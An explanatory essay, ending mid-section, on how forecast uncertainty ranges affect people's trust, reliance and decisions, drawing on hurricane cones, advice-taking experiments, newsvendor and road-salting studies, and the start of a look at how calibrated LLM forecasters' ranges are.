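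People can blame a forecast for missing even when the outcome fell within its range. After Hurricane Ian struck south-west Florida in September 2022, residents complained that the forecast cone had not accurately shown where the storm would come ashore. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, pointed out that the landfall site had been inside the cone or on its edge throughout the forecasts.

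During the 2026 season, the National Hurricane Center also published a trial version, the *Experimental Tropical Cyclone Forecast Cone Graphic*, which replaces the circles with ellipses that should each contain the storm's centre 90% of the time. People who assume the centre will stay inside the cone would be wrong roughly one time in ten instead of one in three. They would still be wrong to think that the area outside was safe from wind and rain, and if the new cone is wider, more of them may take it for a bigger storm.

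## Whether a range makes people trust and follow a forecast

Whether people understand a range does not determine whether they follow the forecast. In the largest set of experiments on whether ranges make people follow forecasts, adding one made them slightly more likely to do so, but there was little sign that it helped them tell good forecasts from bad ones.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

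Trust is how favourably a person rates a forecaster or a forecast. Reliance is how far the person's own answer or action moves towards the forecast. Either can occur without the other. For example, a baker might think highly of a forecaster and still bake her usual number of loaves, or follow a forecaster she has doubts about because she has nothing better.

To measure reliance, researchers often ask people for a number, show them a forecast and let them revise. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the forecast that they then cover:

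**weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (forecast − first answer)**

Suppose the baker expects to sell 80 loaves, sees a forecast of 100 and changes her number to 85. She has moved 5 loaves out of a possible 20, so the weight is 0.25. It would be 0 if she had ignored the forecast and 1 if she had adopted it.

The measure can give extreme values when the first guess is close to the forecast. If the baker had guessed 99 and ended on 102, the weight would be 3. Researchers usually cap such values, and their formulas vary. Leffrang (2025), in *Imperfections of Machine Learning*, ignores the direction of the change, so a baker who moved from 80 to 75, away from the forecast, would also score 0.25.

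Some forecasts should be ignored, so giving a forecast a high weight isn't always good. Appropriate reliance means following good forecasts more than bad ones. For advice that is either right or wrong, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes appropriate reliance as accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. With numerical forecasts, reliance is a matter of degree, and a range should help people judge how far to move toward the forecast.

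Suppose the baker's own guesses have errors with a standard deviation of 24 loaves, and the forecaster's errors are unrelated to hers. If neither tends to guess too high or too low, the weight that gives the smallest squared error on average is

**best weight = (her standard deviation)² / [(her standard deviation)² + (the forecaster's standard deviation)²]**

A calibrated 90% range of 80 to 120 implies that the forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of about 12. The best weight on the forecast is then 0.8, and the baker should move from 80 loaves to 96. If the range were 60 to 140, the best weight would be 0.5 and she should move only to 90. In practice, the same rainstorm would throw off both of their estimates, so their errors would be correlated and the exact weights would change, but a wider range should still move her less.

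A useful range would lead people to rely more on reliable forecasts and less on unreliable ones, so it isn't enough to know whether ranges make people follow forecasts more.

### Twelve experiments on following advice

For their 2023 paper, Gaertig and Simmons ran 12 experiments with 17,615 people in the United States. Participants first made their own predictions about sports results, Covid-19 deaths or other people's answers to a survey. They then saw another forecast, which came from a statistical model in ten experiments and a human adviser in two. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 points in an American football game. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of 30 to 60 points.

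In most of the experiments, people then chose whether to submit their own number or the forecast, and could win a bonus if the number they submitted was accurate. In studies 10 and 11 they could revise their number instead, so the results for those two are weights of advice:

| Study | What people predicted | Participants | Followed the forecast without a range | Followed it with a range | Significant difference? |
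|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basketball points | 381 | 32.3% | 35.4% | No |
| 2 | Basketball points | 377 | 18.7% | 25.0% | Yes |
| 3 | Basketball points (one choice for all games) | 376 | 10.4% | 17.5% | Yes |
| 4 | Baseball hits | 1,076 | 50.6% | 49.6% | No |
| 5 | Baseball hits | 1,222 | 39.6% | 40.5% | No |
| 6 | Baseball hits (random advice) | 1,233 | 31.1% | 35.4% | Yes |
| 7 | Baseball hits (good or random advice) | 1,205 | 30.1% | 32.4% | No |
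| 8 | Football points | 1,156 | 35.3% | 39.1% | Yes |
| 9 | Football points | 3,842 | 30.4% | 33.1% | Yes |
| 10 | Football points | 1,166 | 0.30 | 0.32 | No |
| 11 | Covid-19 deaths | 3,622 | 0.48 | 0.52 | Yes |
| 12 | Survey answers | 1,959 | 34.8% | 40.6% (75% range), 40.8% (95% range) | Yes |

In the ten sports studies, a range made people about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the forecast. The effect is small, but it was in the same direction in 11 of the 12 studies, and the difference in the other study was only one point.

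It is also small compared with how much people underused the forecasts. In every sports study with good advice, the model's forecasts were closer to the results on average than the participants' own. But in study 9, participants chose the model's forecast only a third of the time when it came with a range.

The increase in following came mostly from people whose own guess fell outside the range. In study 12, when a guess lay outside the 95% range, people chose the adviser's number 46.3% of the time, compared with 36.3% for similar guesses when people saw no range. When a guess lay inside the range, seeing the range if anything made people more likely to keep their guess. The split was clearer in the Covid-19 study, where the weight of advice rose from 0.49 to 0.56 for people whose guess was outside the range and fell from 0.43 to 0.37 for people whose guess was inside it.

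People therefore seem to use a range partly to check their own guesses. This is sensible if the range is calibrated, since a guess outside a good forecaster's 95% range is probably mistaken. But it also gives an overprecise forecaster an unearned advantage, because more people's guesses will fall outside a range that is too narrow.

A second reason was that people thought the adviser's forecasts were more accurate when they came with a range. In study 12, they rated the forecasts' accuracy at about 5.7 on a nine-point scale with a range and 5.4 without one, although the best guesses were identical. Their ratings of their own guesses didn't change. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that people know sports and surveys are unpredictable, so an adviser who acknowledges this seems more credible to them.

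### Good advice and bad advice

Study 7 tested whether a range makes people more selective about which forecasts they follow. Half of the participants saw a model's forecasts of how many hits two baseball teams would get. The other half saw forecasts that the researchers had altered by adding or subtracting between 5 and 8 hits at random. People followed the unaltered forecasts about 8 percentage points more often than the altered ones, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. Showing a range didn't detectably improve that ability, because it had almost exactly the same effect on how often people followed each kind of forecast.

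That result is fairly weak on its own. The range's overall effect in study 7 was about 2 points and not statistically significant, so there was little effect to compare between the two groups. Judging from the standard errors, a range could have widened or narrowed the 8-point gap by up to about 6 points without the study detecting it.

The ranges also gave people no way to tell which advice was bad, because both groups saw 90% ranges that reached 9 hits either side of the best guess. If those ranges were calibrated for the good forecasts and errors followed a bell curve, they would have contained the result only about two-thirds of the time for the spoiled ones. To contain it 90% of the time, the spoiled forecasts would have needed ranges of about 14 hits either side. Study 7 therefore tested how people respond when a bad forecaster claims to be as precise as a good one, and found no sign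 that the range helped them spot the bad forecaster.

In Study 6, all the advice was a random number between 13 and 26 hits, and participants' own predictions were better on average. Adding a range still raised the share of choices that went to the adviser from 31.1% to 35.4%. The range's effect wasn't significantly different for participants who had first seen the adviser's record on earlier games.

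In Study 12, 75% ranges and 95% ranges were equally persuasive. This doesn't show that people ignore width, because the two ranges described the same uncertainty. When the adviser guessed that 56 out of 100 people preferred politics to sports, the 75% range was 50 to 62 and the 95% range was 46 to 66. Both fit a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 5, so a careful reader should have given both forecasts the same weight. The result should reassure forecasters who worry that a wide range will lose them their audience, at least if they state the percentage, but it doesn't show how people react to a forecaster who is less certain.

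The ranges in study 12 also contained the right answer less often than stated. The researchers set the adviser's best guess at exactly the right answer one time in five, 5 away from it two times in five, and 11 away the rest of the time. Neither kind of range extended as far as 11 from the best guess, so both contained the right answer only 60% of the time. Participants got no feedback and couldn't have known this. The "95%" ranges persuaded as many participants as the "75%" ones, although their stated coverage was much further from the actual 60%.

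The studies suggest that a range persuades people to follow a forecast whether or not the forecast is good. That helps when the forecast is better than people's own guesses, as most of the forecasts in these studies were. None of these studies tested whether people follow a forecast less when an honest forecaster widens the range and keeps the percentage the same.

### When width does vary

*When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (McGrath, Mehta and colleagues, 2020) came closer to that test. In the study, 95 people estimated monthly apartment rents in Cambridge, Massachusetts, then saw a model's prediction and could revise their estimates. One group saw only the prediction. Each of the other four also saw a curve showing how likely each rent was according to the model. Two of the curves were bell-shaped, one narrow with a standard deviation of $80 and one wide with a standard deviation of $250.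 The other two had the same spread as the wide bell, but one was lopsided and the other had two peaks with very little probability in between.

People who saw the narrow curve ended up closest to the model's prediction, as they should have. But people who saw the other curves also ended up at least as close to it as those who saw no curve. This included the two-peaked curve, where the prediction sat in the dip between the peaks, at a rent that was unlikely according to the model. McGrath and colleagues concluded that showing uncertainty is "an effective tool for persuading humans" to agree with a model, whatever the curve's shape.

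The evidence for this is thin. With only about 19 people per group, the differences in how close people finished to the model were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the differences in how far they moved were further from significance (p = 0.17). The experiment also can't show whether anyone was right to follow the model, because the researchers treated its predictions as the true rents and gave the bonus to the people whose estimates were closest to them. Still, if people had read the curves as the weighting formula recommends, they should have moved toward the model much less with the wide curves than with the narrow one, and there is little sign that they did.

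### A band against many paths

How a chart shows uncertainty may matter more than whether it shows any. In *Should I Follow this Model?*, Leffrang and Müller (2021) asked 79 students to forecast how many hospital beds Covid-19 patients would occupy one, two and three weeks ahead. The students then saw a model's forecast and could revise their own. Depending on the task, the forecast appeared as a single line, a line inside a shaded 95% band, or a line among 20 simulated paths.

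The band made no detectable difference compared with the single line, but the 20 paths made students follow the model less. On the researchers' logarithmic scale, students with the paths typically moved less than half as far from their first forecast as they did with the single line, and finished about 45% further from the model. The figure for movement is not very reliable, because the analysis counted students who didn't move as having moved by 0.001, and a few more such students would lower the average a lot. The figure for distance from the model doesn't have that problem, and it also shows students following the model less.

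Despite appearances, the result for the band doesn't contradict Gaertig and Simmons, because the experiment was too small to detect effects like theirs. The band could have cut the size of students' revisions by 40% or doubled it without the researchers being able to tell. In Gaertig and Simmons's studies, weight of advice rose by less than a tenth, and they needed thousands of people to measure the increases.

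To explain the result for the paths, Leffrang and Müller suggest that the paths made students notice the uncertainty, while the band let them look at the central line and ignore the rest. They also acknowledge that the overlapping lines may just have confused people.

Following the model less was not obviously a mistake. The model's median error was 10.86, compared with 17.70 for the students' first forecasts, so it was usually better. But it was occasionally far off, and its average error was slightly larger than theirs, at 33.22 compared with 31.46. A student who wanted to avoid very large errors therefore had some reason to hesitate, even though following the model was the better way to be close most of the time. The students weren't paid for accuracy.

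*Visualizing Uncertainty in Time Series Forecasts* (Leffrang and Müller, 2025) compared the same three kinds of display in a larger experiment with 239 people. Leffrang and Müller report that people who saw the band had more confidence in the model, followed it more and made smaller errors than people who saw either the single line or the many paths.

The two researchers describe this as a U-shaped relationship, in which both too little and too much visible uncertainty do harm, but three displays are weak evidence for a curve. A display of many paths also differs from a band in other ways, including how cluttered it looks, so the amount of uncertainty people noticed may not be what mattered. It is safer to conclude that a plain band doesn't seem to put people off and that a display of many paths can.

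### Trust in published numbers

Most research on trust has been about facts rather than forecasts. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) ran four experiments with 4,249 people, using statistics such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. Some people read only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also read a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or were told that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

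Combining the experiments gave these effects, in standard deviations of people's ratings:

| | Range of numbers | Uncertainty in words |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the figure seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the figure | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

People noticed the range, but it reduced their trust in the figure only a little and their trust in its source hardly at all. The sentence saying "somewhat higher or lower" reduced trust more, perhaps because it leaves people to imagine how much. A test with 1,531 readers on the live BBC News website found no significant loss of trust when a story gave the unemployment rate as an estimated 3.9%, "between 3.7% and 4.1%". *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports much the same result for Covid-19 statistics shown to 10,519 people.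 A range may have slightly lowered trust in the number, but it had no effect on trust in the source.

An average can be near zero because people react in opposite ways. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes earlier studies of environmental health risks in which between 25% and 49% of participants took ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% took them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

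### Why the results differ

A range seems to make people rely more on a sports forecast but trust an unemployment figure slightly less. This may be partly because people assume different things about the two numbers when no range is given. People know a football score is uncertain in advance, so a forecast of exactly 45 points seems unrealistic, and a range makes it seem more sensible. But many readers may never have considered that an official unemployment count could be wrong. They learn this from the range, and van der Bles and colleagues think it is reasonable for them to then trust the number a little less.

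Studies also differ in what they measure. A reader can rate a figure as less trustworthy and still use it because it is the best one available. Someone who would move their own estimate a third of the way towards a forecast may still keep that estimate if they have to choose between the two. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, suspected that this difference between blending and choosing had already misled researchers. Studies that asked people which forecast they preferred had found that feedback turned them away from algorithms, while studies of advice-taking had found the opposite.

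Studies still disagree mostly because they compared different ways of expressing uncertainty. A shaded band or a pair of numbers usually leaves reliance on the forecast unchanged or raises it slightly. The clearest drops were in reliance when people saw 20 possible paths on a chart, and in trust when they read vague words about the uncertainty.

### Advice from newer AI systems

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have mostly tested signals of uncertainty other than ranges, such as the probability that an AI system's answer is right. The results are mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that when people could see an AI system's confidence, they followed the system more if it was correct and less if it was wrong.

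*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports one experiment in which adding probabilities or explanations to an AI's prediction made no detectable difference to accuracy. People working alone got 24.6% of answers right, and people who saw the prediction, with or without these additions, got between 53.5% and 60.5%. People were also much better at agreeing with the AI when it was right than at reaching the right answer when it was wrong.

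Detailed uncertainty signals can even make people less critical. In an experiment with a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) found that marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words made people agree with the model more but did not help them spot its errors. In research cited by *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, hedged answers instead made people accept an AI's advice less often, but they were no better at judging which advice to accept.

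None of these experiments compared people's responses to an LLM's numerical forecast with and without a range. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) studied AI advice on numerical forecasts, but didn't vary whether the advice came with a range. When people had advice from two AI systems, they gave their own first number about a third of the weight in their final forecast.

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that experts using a forecasting tool felt less confident in their decisions when the forecast included its uncertainty. Their confidence wasn't significantly related to how well they did the task, so the drop doesn't mean that showing uncertainty made their schedules worse.

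An assistant can be helpful without being well calibrated. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate even when the researchers had prompted the assistant to be overconfident. The experiment doesn't show why. People may have used the assistant's information but discounted its stated confidence, or copied estimates that happened to be good. If they copied, the same overconfidence would do more harm on questions where the assistant's estimates are poor.

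## What a range is worth to a decision

People can follow a forecast more closely without making better decisions. A range helps a decision only if it leads someone to a better choice than the point forecast alone would have. Whether it can do that depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

### When the best order differs from the forecast

Suppose the baker's forecast for next Saturday has a median of 100 loaves, so demand is equally likely to be above or below 100, and an 80% range of 80 to 120. Earlier examples used the same limits for a 90% range. An 80% range with these limits implies more uncertainty, with a standard deviation of about 15.6 loaves instead of 12.

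If the baker loses $2 for every loaf she is short and $2 for every loaf left over, she should bake 100 whether the range is 95 to 105 or 40 to 160. In either case, a 101st loaf would be about as likely to go unsold as to sell. She can still use the range to judge how much she might lose, which could matter if she were deciding whether to open at all.

Now suppose a missing loaf costs $3, because she loses the profit and annoys a customer, while an unsold loaf costs only $1. The best order follows from thinking about one loaf at a time:

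1. The baker plans to bake q loaves and considers one more.
2. If demand turns out to be above q, the extra loaf saves her $3. Otherwise it costs her $1.
3. The extra loaf is worth baking as long as 3 × P(demand above q) is greater than 1 × P(demand at or below q).
4. The two sides are equal when the chance of demand at or below q is 3/4, so she should stop there.

The same steps work for any pair of costs, and give the rule

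**best quantile = cost of a missing unit / (cost of a missing unit + cost of a surplus unit)**

For the baker, that is the 0.75 quantile. On a bell curve it lies 0.67 standard deviations above the median, so she should bake about 110 loaves.

To see how much this saves, take the height of the standard bell curve at the chosen order, which is 0.399 at the median and 0.318 at the 0.75 quantile. For these two orders, the expected cost is that height times the sum of the two unit costs times the standard deviation. Baking 100 loaves costs 0.399 × 4 × 15.6, or about $24.90, and baking 110 costs about $19.80. With the same forecast and other costs, the results would be:

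| Cost of a missing loaf | Cost of an unsold loaf | Best quantile | Best order | Expected cost of best order | Expected cost of baking 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | $3.00 | 0.25 | 89.5 | $19.80 | $24.90 |
| $2.00 | $2.00 | 0.50 | 100 | $24.90 | $24.90 |
| $3.00 | $1.00 | 0.75 | 110.5 | $19.80 | $24.90 |
| $3.60 | $0.40 | 0.90 | 120 | $11.00 | $24.90 |

A range is worth more when the costs of guessing too high and too low are more unequal. *Choice under uncertainty*, a chapter from a forecasting textbook, gives the example of a shop whose bagels cost 10 cents to make and sell for $1.50. Each bagel the shop is short costs it $1.40 in lost profit, and each surplus one costs it 10 cents, so it should bake to the 0.93 quantile of demand. If demand has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 80, that is about 618 bagels. On those figures, lost profit and waste would average about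 $48 a day if the shop baked 500 bagels and about $16 if it baked 618.

The sales manager who asked for a single figure does need one for the order, but it is different from the forecast. In the example, the shop's forecast is 500 and its order is 618, and working out the order from the forecast requires knowing both the uncertainty and the costs.

The order doesn't have to be exact, because costs rise slowly near the best choice. Suppose the baker's range is only 40% as wide as it should be, like some of the ranges in Soll and Klayman's research. She would then bake 104 loaves instead of 110, at an expected cost of about $21.60, and still get about two-thirds of the possible saving.

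People don't always adjust their orders in the right direction when a range widens. If the baker's 80% range widened to 60 to 140, her best order would rise to 121 with the $3 and $1 costs, and fall to 79 with the costs reversed. Economists call this kind of choice the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy newspapers before knowing how many will sell. In an experiment reported in *Newsvendor Decisions under Stochastic and Strategic Uncertainties* (2025), people with low profit margins ordered less when demand was more uncertain, as they should. But people with high margins, who had more to lose from running out, didn't order significantly more. They may have seen ordering less as the cautious response to uncertainty.

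### Yes-or-no decisions

Some decisions have no quantity to adjust. A road manager who expects a cold night either salts the road or doesn't. In a task that LeClerc (2014), in *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty*, used for several experiments, salting costs $1,000, and a freezing night on an unsalted road brings a $6,000 penalty. If p is the chance of freezing, leaving the road unsalted has an expected cost of 6,000 × p. Salting is the cheaper choice when

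**p > 1,000 / 6,000, or about 17%**

Suppose the forecast low is 35°F and the road freezes at 32°F. A road manager who saw only the point forecast would probably not salt. If the 80% range is 30°F to 40°F, the chance of freezing is about 22% on a bell curve, so the manager should salt. If the range is 33°F to 37°F, the chance is about 3%, and salting would waste money. The point forecast is the same in both cases, so the manager needs the range to decide.

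But the manager can infer only that the chance of freezing is more than 10%, because the lower limit is 30°F, and less than 50%, because the median is 35°F. The 17% threshold lies between the two, so the manager must estimate how much of the probability lies below 32°F.

A forecaster who knew the costs could avoid this by choosing the percentage to suit the decision. The temperature has a one-in-six chance of falling below the lower limit of a 67% range, so the manager could salt whenever that limit was at or below freezing. The best order for the baker with $3 and $1 costs is the upper limit of a 50% range. No single percentage suits everyone, because other shops and towns would have different costs.

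### Production planners who gained nothing from ranges

In theory, ranges should help people whose mistakes have unequal costs. Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson tested this in *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?* (2010). They asked people to decide how much of various products to make for the following week. For some, making too little cost twice as much per unit as making too much, and for others it was the other way round. Participants received a point forecast, a 50% range or a 95% range.

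The ranges didn't improve people's decisions. They also made people less likely to respond appropriately to the unequal costs, even though ranges are mainly useful for helping people do that.

When an error in one direction costs twice as much as an error in the other, the best choice is the 2/3 or 1/3 quantile, which is 0.43 standard deviations above or below the median on a bell curve. Neither the 50% range nor the 95% range has a limit there, so people had to find a point inside the range.

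They also had little to gain from choosing the best quantity. If demand was bell-shaped, making exactly that quantity instead of the median would have cut their costs by only 9%, which is hard to detect. But the small gain doesn't explain why ranges weakened the response to costs. People may have felt that a range already allowed for the uncertainty, so they didn't need to add their own safety margin. Or the limits may have drawn their attention away from the costs. The result doesn't favour either explanation.

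Goodwin and colleagues suggested a simple rule of thumb for using ranges, and found that applying it to 85% ranges would lead to nearly optimal decisions. Dividing the range in proportion to the costs has that property, though it may not be the rule they had in mind. If a missing unit costs twice as much as a surplus one, the planner chooses the value two-thirds of the way from the lower limit to the upper. An 85% range extends 1.44 standard deviations each side of the median, so this value is 0.48 standard deviations above the median, close to the best value of 0.43.

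Other ranges do less well under this rule, but still better than ignoring the costs:

| Range used, with costs of 2 to 1 | Order, in standard deviations above the median | Expected cost compared with the best order |
|---|---|---|
| None (order the median) | 0 | 9.7% higher |
| 50% | 0.22 | 2.2% higher |
| 80% | 0.43 | Almost identical |
| 85% | 0.48 | 0.1% higher |
| 95% | 0.65 | 2.4% higher |

Dividing the range works because the percentiles near the middle of a bell curve are almost evenly spaced, so the point a given fraction of the way up the range is close to the right quantile. The best range for the rule is about 80% when one mistake costs twice as much as the other, 85% when it costs five times as much and 89% when it costs nine times as much, so 85% is a good single choice for moderately unequal costs. But 80% would have suited the experiment's costs slightly better, which is a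 reason to doubt that the researchers used exactly this rule.

The rule also works for the baker. With costs of 3 to 1, she would bake 110 loaves, which is three-quarters of the way from 80 to 120. But this only shows what would happen if people followed the rule. The planners already had ranges and didn't use them well.

### Best-case and worst-case stories

*Choice under uncertainty* introduces prediction intervals as a "best case" and a "worst case". A forecaster might also describe how each extreme could come about, hoping to make the range easier to use. Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) tested these descriptions on 68 business students in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*.

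Each student saw charts of the past 20 weeks' demand for six phones and tablets. For each product, they forecast the next week's demand, said how likely it was to be within 5% of their forecast, and decided how many units to make, up to 750 in total across the products. Some students also read two short stories about each product. In one pair, good reviews and a favourable economy might raise demand for a phone, and a dispute with a supplier might lower it. One group read mild versions of the stories and another read stronger ones.

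The stories made the students' forecasts and production decisions worse:

| | No stories | Mild stories | Strong stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average forecast error, in units | 16.9 | 24.3 | 23.4 |
| Average chance of meeting all demand for a product | 44.9% | 42.2% | 42.6% |
| Expected total sales, in units | 665 | 628 | 643 |

Average demand was 125 units for every product, and the ups and downs on the charts were random. A student who ordered 125 units of each product would have done better than the average student in any group, with a 50% chance of meeting demand for each product and expected total sales of 696.

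The stories seem to have hurt the students' decisions by making their forecasts worse. Even without stories, students read too much into the latest week's demand. When it was 10 units above the product's average, their forecasts tended to be about 11 units too high, compared with about 15 for students who saw stories. The researchers think students paid attention to whichever story fitted the latest movement and dismissed the other. When the researchers replaced the students' forecasts with ones from a software package and kept each student's adjustment for production, the groups no longer differed significantly.

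The stories didn't make students less overconfident either. Their answers implied a standard deviation of 5 or 6 units, whether the true figure was 12.5 or 25. Yet students who read the stories rated them above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting.

These results are a warning more about stories than about ranges, because the stories contained no numbers. The experiment also put the stories at a disadvantage, because demand was random by design. A supplier dispute couldn't affect it, though in a real company a dispute would be a good reason to lower the forecast. Still, the results show that giving people both extremes doesn't guarantee that they will weigh both.

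### Frost forecasts that helped

Experiments on weather decisions have been more encouraging. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*, Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) reported that people made better decisions when forecasts included the uncertainty, and that including it reduced the harm done by inaccurate forecasts.

In the first experiment LeClerc describes, 304 students played the road manager for 120 imaginary nights, deciding each time whether to spend $1,000 on salt or risk the $6,000 penalty. Everyone saw a forecast low, such as 35°F, and learned the actual temperature after each decision. Some saw nothing else. Others also saw the chance of freezing, as a percentage or as a number of "days like this" out of 100. A fourth group also received a recommendation to salt or not, based on the 17% threshold. Students earned real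 money if they managed their budgets well.

LeClerc scored each choice by its expected cost, so that a lucky gamble didn't count as a good decision. The table shows how much more people's choices cost per night than the best ones, for the 150 students who saw a run of fairly accurate forecasts before a run of inaccurate ones:

| What people saw with the forecast low | Average extra cost per night |
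|---|---|
| Nothing | $330 |
| A recommendation | $293 |
| The chance of freezing as a percentage | $223 |
| The chance of freezing as days out of 100 | $205 |

Showing people the chance of freezing removed about a third of the extra cost, and they trusted the forecasts more. It also made their decisions less vulnerable to inaccurate forecasts. But it made no significant difference to the decisions of the 134 students who saw the inaccurate forecasts first. LeClerc suggests the early errors had done lasting damage.

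Even the students who benefited still made many mistakes. On nights when the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, and salting was the better choice, those who saw percentages left the road unsalted 65% of the time, compared with 51% for those who saw only the temperature. Some students who had seen percentages later described the thresholds they had used, which averaged 31%. Of the 155 students who saw the chance of freezing in either form, only two mentioned comparing the cost of salt with the penalty.

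Recommendations that applied the correct 17% threshold for people didn't lead to significantly cheaper choices. In a second experiment, LeClerc explained the calculation to some students and the long-run benefit of following the advice to others, but neither explanation significantly reduced expected cost. In a third, students who saw both the chance of freezing and a recommendation saved $67 to $87 a night compared with students who saw only the temperature. LeClerc favors showing both, but nobody in that experiment saw the chance of freezing alone, so adding the recommendation may have made no difference.

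### Probabilities and ranges

The road managers benefited and the production planners didn't, probably because the road managers received the number their decision depended on. A road manager who sees "20% chance of freezing" only has to decide whether 20% is high enough to act on. A planner who sees a range has to work out which quantile to plan for, given the costs, and then estimate where it falls between the limits.

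A yes-or-no decision also leaves more room for error. Someone who salts only when the chance of freezing is above 31% will still make the right choice on most nights, because the chance is usually either well above that or below 17%. The planners had no such simple guide, because even when they know that demand is very uncertain, they have to consider the costs before they can tell whether to make more or less.

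But the need to convert a range can't be the only reason. The road-salting task comes from an earlier study by Roulston, Bolton and colleagues, *A laboratory study of the benefits of including uncertainty information*. According to LeClerc, people in that study who saw only a range around the forecast and the chance of the temperature falling inside it chose better than those with a point forecast, though they still had to estimate the chance of freezing themselves. People may find it easier to estimate chances for the weather, which they have watched all their lives, than for demand for an unfamiliar product. In LeClerc's experiments they could also learn from 120 results.

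A direct test would give two groups of planners the same costs and the same demand forecast, but show one group a range and the other the chance that demand exceeds each of several quantities. If the second group did better, the best explanation would be that planners have difficulty converting a range into those chances.

### Measuring decisions against an ideal user

Comparing two groups shows which one decided better, but not how much either could have gained. If two displays produce equally good decisions, people may have used both equally poorly, or neither may have contained useful information.

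Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, deal with this by calculating how an ideal user would do in the same experiment. This imaginary user knows how often each kind of case comes up and always makes the best choice on the information available. The method needs two scores. The baseline is the ideal user's average score without seeing the forecast display, and the benchmark is the average score after seeing it. The difference between them is the value of the information. The share of that value that real people capture is

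**(people's average score − baseline) / (benchmark − baseline)**

Their worked example is another road-salting decision. The forecast low is always 5°C, but its standard deviation is equally likely to be 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees. The chance of freezing is therefore 0.6%, 4.8%, 10.6% or 15.9%, with an average of 8.0%. Salting on a night that doesn't freeze costs 10 points, and failing to salt on a night that does costs 100. At those costs, salting is worthwhile when the chance of freezing is above about 9%. (The paper puts the threshold at 10%, which leads to the same choices.)

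Without the display, the ideal user never salts and loses 7.96 points a night on average. With a range, the ideal user salts on the two riskier kinds of night and loses 5.69, so the range is worth 2.27 points a night. The point forecast is worth nothing because it is the same every night. If real people lost an average of 6.8 points with the range, they would be getting about half of its value.

Researchers can make this calculation before they recruit participants. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) uses the ideal user's expected loss to compare forms of uncertainty information about AI predictions.

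The baseline is demanding because the ideal user already knows how uncertain the forecasts usually are, so a range keeps helping this user only if its width changes. If the baker's range were 40 loaves wide every Saturday, an ideal user would soon learn to bake 10 more than the forecast and wouldn't need to see the range again.

Suppose the median is always 100 and the 80% range is 90 to 110 on half of all Saturdays and 60 to 140 on the rest. With costs of $3 and $1, the average costs would be:

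| How the baker decides | Average cost per Saturday |
|---|---|
| Always bakes 100 | $31.10 |
| Always bakes 109, the best fixed order | $26.90 |
| Bakes 105 or 121, depending on the range | $24.80 |

Two-thirds of the saving comes from a fixed safety margin, and the rest comes from seeing the range each week. An experiment that compared only the first and last rows would make the weekly range look three times as valuable as it is.

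Fernandes and colleagues ran an experiment in which people decided when to go to a bus stop after seeing an uncertain arrival time. They reported that with one display, half of people's decisions scored above 95% of the optimum. Wu and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and calculated that an ideal user who never looked at a display and always left at the same time would have scored 92%, 90% or 96% of the optimum, depending on the version of the task. Looking at the display would have raised such a user's pay by only 2% to 7%, so participants had little reason to study it.

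Researchers also have to give people enough information to find the right answer before they can say that people used it badly. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, found that only 10 of 39 recent studies that claimed to find biased decisions had given participants enough. The experiment on best-case and worst-case stories also left out necessary information. The researchers told students that making too much and making too little had different costs, but not what the costs were, so no quantity was clearly best.

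Comparing people with the ideal user can also help show why they score lower. Suppose someone in the frost example salts on all the safer nights and never on the riskier ones. They would lose 11.5 points a night, which is worse than ignoring the forecast. But their choices separate the safer nights from the riskier ones perfectly, so they must have understood the display. Reversing every choice would give them the ideal user's score. Wu and colleagues use this idea to separate the points people lose because they can't tell forecasts apart from the points they lose because they can but still choose badly.

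In the bus experiment, people's choices reflected more than 60% of the available information with almost every display. The larger problem was that many people didn't use that information to time their decisions well. Those who saw a range had the most trouble, and in one version of the task they did slightly worse than an ideal user would have done without looking at the display.

In this reanalysis, people who read a sentence giving a single limit and its probability scored best, although the original paper had ranked some of the graphical displays higher. The best sentence used a 60% probability in two versions of the task and 85% in the third. These sentences contained slightly less information than the full range of arrival times, but they left people with less to work out. The ranking is uncertain because the scores come from a statistical model of people's choices, and Wu and colleagues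 couldn't exactly reproduce the original figures. But it supports the idea that people often understand a range but struggle to act on it.

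## How accurate AI forecasters' ranges are

The calculations in the previous section assumed calibrated ranges, but an AI assistant's ranges may not be calibrated, and a wrong range can lead to bad decisions even when someone uses it perfectly. In most tests, LLMs have given ranges that were too narrow, as people do. But in one large test from November 2026, several newer models came close to their stated coverage.

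### Tests that found narrow ranges

In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested models on FermiEval, their set of 500 questions that call for rough estimates, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The models had to give ranges whose limits were whole powers of ten, such as a trillion to 100 trillion pennies.

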